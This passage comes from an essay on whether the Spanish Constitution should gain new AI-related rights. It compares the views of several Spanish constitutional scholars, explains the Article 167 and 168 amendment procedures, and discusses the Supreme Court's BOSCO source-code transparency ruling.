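Most of these rules come from the EU, and none of them required a new right in the Spanish Constitution. This supports Presno Linera's view that legislation is the more urgent task. But Spain is less prepared than the table suggests. Cotino argues that the AI Act regulates high-risk systems without authorising public bodies to use them, so public bodies still need a Spanish or EU statute that is clear enough and has its own safeguards.

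### The other constitutional lawyers

None of the seven respondents to the 2025 survey asks for a long list of new constitutional rights. Lucrecio Rebollo, of Spain's national distance-learning university, is the closest to Presno Linera. He says the legal protections already exist and only the ways of violating them have changed. Ana Aba also prefers interpretation and stronger safeguards. She doubts that an amendment could get the necessary political support, and fears that technology would soon make it obsolete. Balaguer wants lawyers to review the whole system of rights, but expects national constitutions to have limited effect because the problems come from global companies.

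Mario Hernández, of the Complutense University of Madrid, thinks most proposed rights are new readings of old ones, but he supports new procedural rights that help people use the rights they already have. His main example is "algorithmic due process", which would apply against companies as well as the state. He also observes that the demand for new substantive rights comes mainly from American writers, which he attributes to the lack of AI regulation in the United States.

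Hernández goes further than Presno Linera. He would give dignity and individual autonomy more weight in the Constitution, and would consider letting people sue when an AI system undermines either. A right to sue over dignity alone would be a new constitutional right, even if he calls it something else.

Cotino doesn't rule out new constitutional rights and thinks they could have educational and symbolic value. But he wants parliament and the courts to act first, with proper budgets and supervisors who have real powers. José Tudela asks for the most, since he thinks a new constitutional chapter on the digital world would be desirable, though he says it is too early for even a partial reform. The chapter would set general principles, include a right to transparency, and commit the state to digital education and to equality.

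Cotino and Tudela also disagree about how hard it would be to amend the Constitution. Cotino calls it extraordinarily difficult, while Tudela says it would take only a pact between the two largest parties. Tudela has in mind the ordinary procedure in Article 167, which requires a three-fifths vote in each chamber. But an amendment that affects Articles 15 to 29, where most of the best-protected rights are, must follow Article 168. That article requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber, a general election, a second two-thirds vote and a referendum. So it would be relatively easy to add a principle about AI, but very hard to add a right with the same protection as privacy or free expression.

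### Writing AI into the Constitution

Sánchez Barrilao, a professor at the University of Granada, makes the fullest case for amending the Spanish Constitution. He considers three ways. Spain could add specific rights as needs appear, such as neurorights, but the Constitution would always lag behind those needs. It could rethink the whole text for a digital society, as Balaguer's work on "the constitution of the algorithm" suggests, but that would be close to writing a new constitution. Sánchez Barrilao prefers a short general clause on AI that would influence how the rest of the Constitution is interpreted, as Article 18.4 did for computing.

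Presno Linera offers a possible starting point in a sentence from the European declaration on digital rights, under which AI must serve people and ultimately aim to increase human well-being. He insists that this sentence should have direct legal force and bind the large technology companies. He also suggests faster procedures for making and changing AI law.

Citing Presno Linera, he accepts that existing rights, and dignity in particular, already provide a basic constitutional regime for AI, but he expects interpretation of them to reach its limits soon. His best argument is for entrenching rights, because those who can influence the legislature can weaken any right that depends on ordinary legislation. He blames pressure from American companies and the Trump administration for the withdrawal of the liability directive, and says that they also want a weaker AI Act. Hernández's reasoning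 also implies that Europeans would have more reason to ask for new rights if the EU began to deregulate.

The proposed sentence is so general that it is hard to see what it would forbid. A company that sells a surveillance system can always say that it increases well-being by reducing crime. Article 18.4 is also short, but it requires parliament to set limits and names honour and privacy among the things to protect. Sánchez Barrilao mentions that the EU has recently relaxed its environmental rules although its treaties protect the environment, which is evidence against relying on entrenchment. He also concedes that his reform is politically very unlikely at present.

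### Clarity, duplication and the BOSCO ruling

A more limited argument for new rights is that people shouldn't have to wait for a court ruling to learn what the Constitution protects. Díez Estella and Oliver García quote the Spanish jurist Piñar Mañas, who thinks the 1978 Constitution is a sufficient framework but would not leave all the interpretation to judges. He wants the legislature to recognise rights such as internet access, digital identity and neurorights. This is compatible with Presno Linera's position, because a statute can clarify what is protected without a constitutional amendment.

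The case against adding constitutional rights is strongest where they would repeat existing ones. If the Constitution protected both privacy and "mental privacy", judges would have to decide whether mental privacy meant something different, and a company could argue that the older right no longer covered thoughts. Adding rights also risks diluting the category. Rebollo complains in the 2025 survey that the label "digital rights" groups a simple power, such as moving one's data to another service, with full fundamental rights. Technology also changes quickly, which is a reason to avoid detailed wording in a text that is so hard to amend. None of these objections applies to a harm that existing rights don't cover.

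The Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025) is a good test of whether such harms exist. In this ruling of 11 September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court ordered the administration to give the foundation Civio the source code of BOSCO, a government program that electricity suppliers use to check whether applicants qualify for a discount on their bills. According to *Comentario transparencia algoritimca* (2025), configuration errors in the program affected thousands of vulnerable people, and Civio had to litigate at length for access.

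The court based its decision on the 2013 transparency statute and weighed public access against the limits the statute allows. It reasoned that when public authorities use automated systems to decide on social rights, they must let citizens understand how the systems work. Sometimes this requires access to the source code, so that people can check whether the program applies the law correctly. In *The Impact of the Bosco Case*, Wisner Glusko calls the ruling a turning point. The survey respondents could not consider it, since Cotino Hueso dates his answers to December 2024 and the journal published the survey in the first half of 2025.

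The result favours restraint in creating new rights, because a statute from 2013 was enough to open up the program. It also helps with collective harm, since Civio could ask for the code without being a rejected applicant. But the ruling supports existing law in general more than the existing catalogue of fundamental rights. The Constitution mentions access to administrative records in Article 105, outside that catalogue, and leaves the details to statute. It would therefore be much easier for Parliament to narrow the access that Civio won than to narrow the right to privacy.

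Tudela's proposed right to transparency would make that harder, so it is a better candidate for the Constitution than most neurorights. He also asks how such a right should apply to private companies, where BOSCO is least helpful. The transparency statute is aimed at public bodies, so if a similar program rejects a bank customer's loan application, she can't use the statute to demand the program's code. Any right she has to an explanation comes mainly from EU law.
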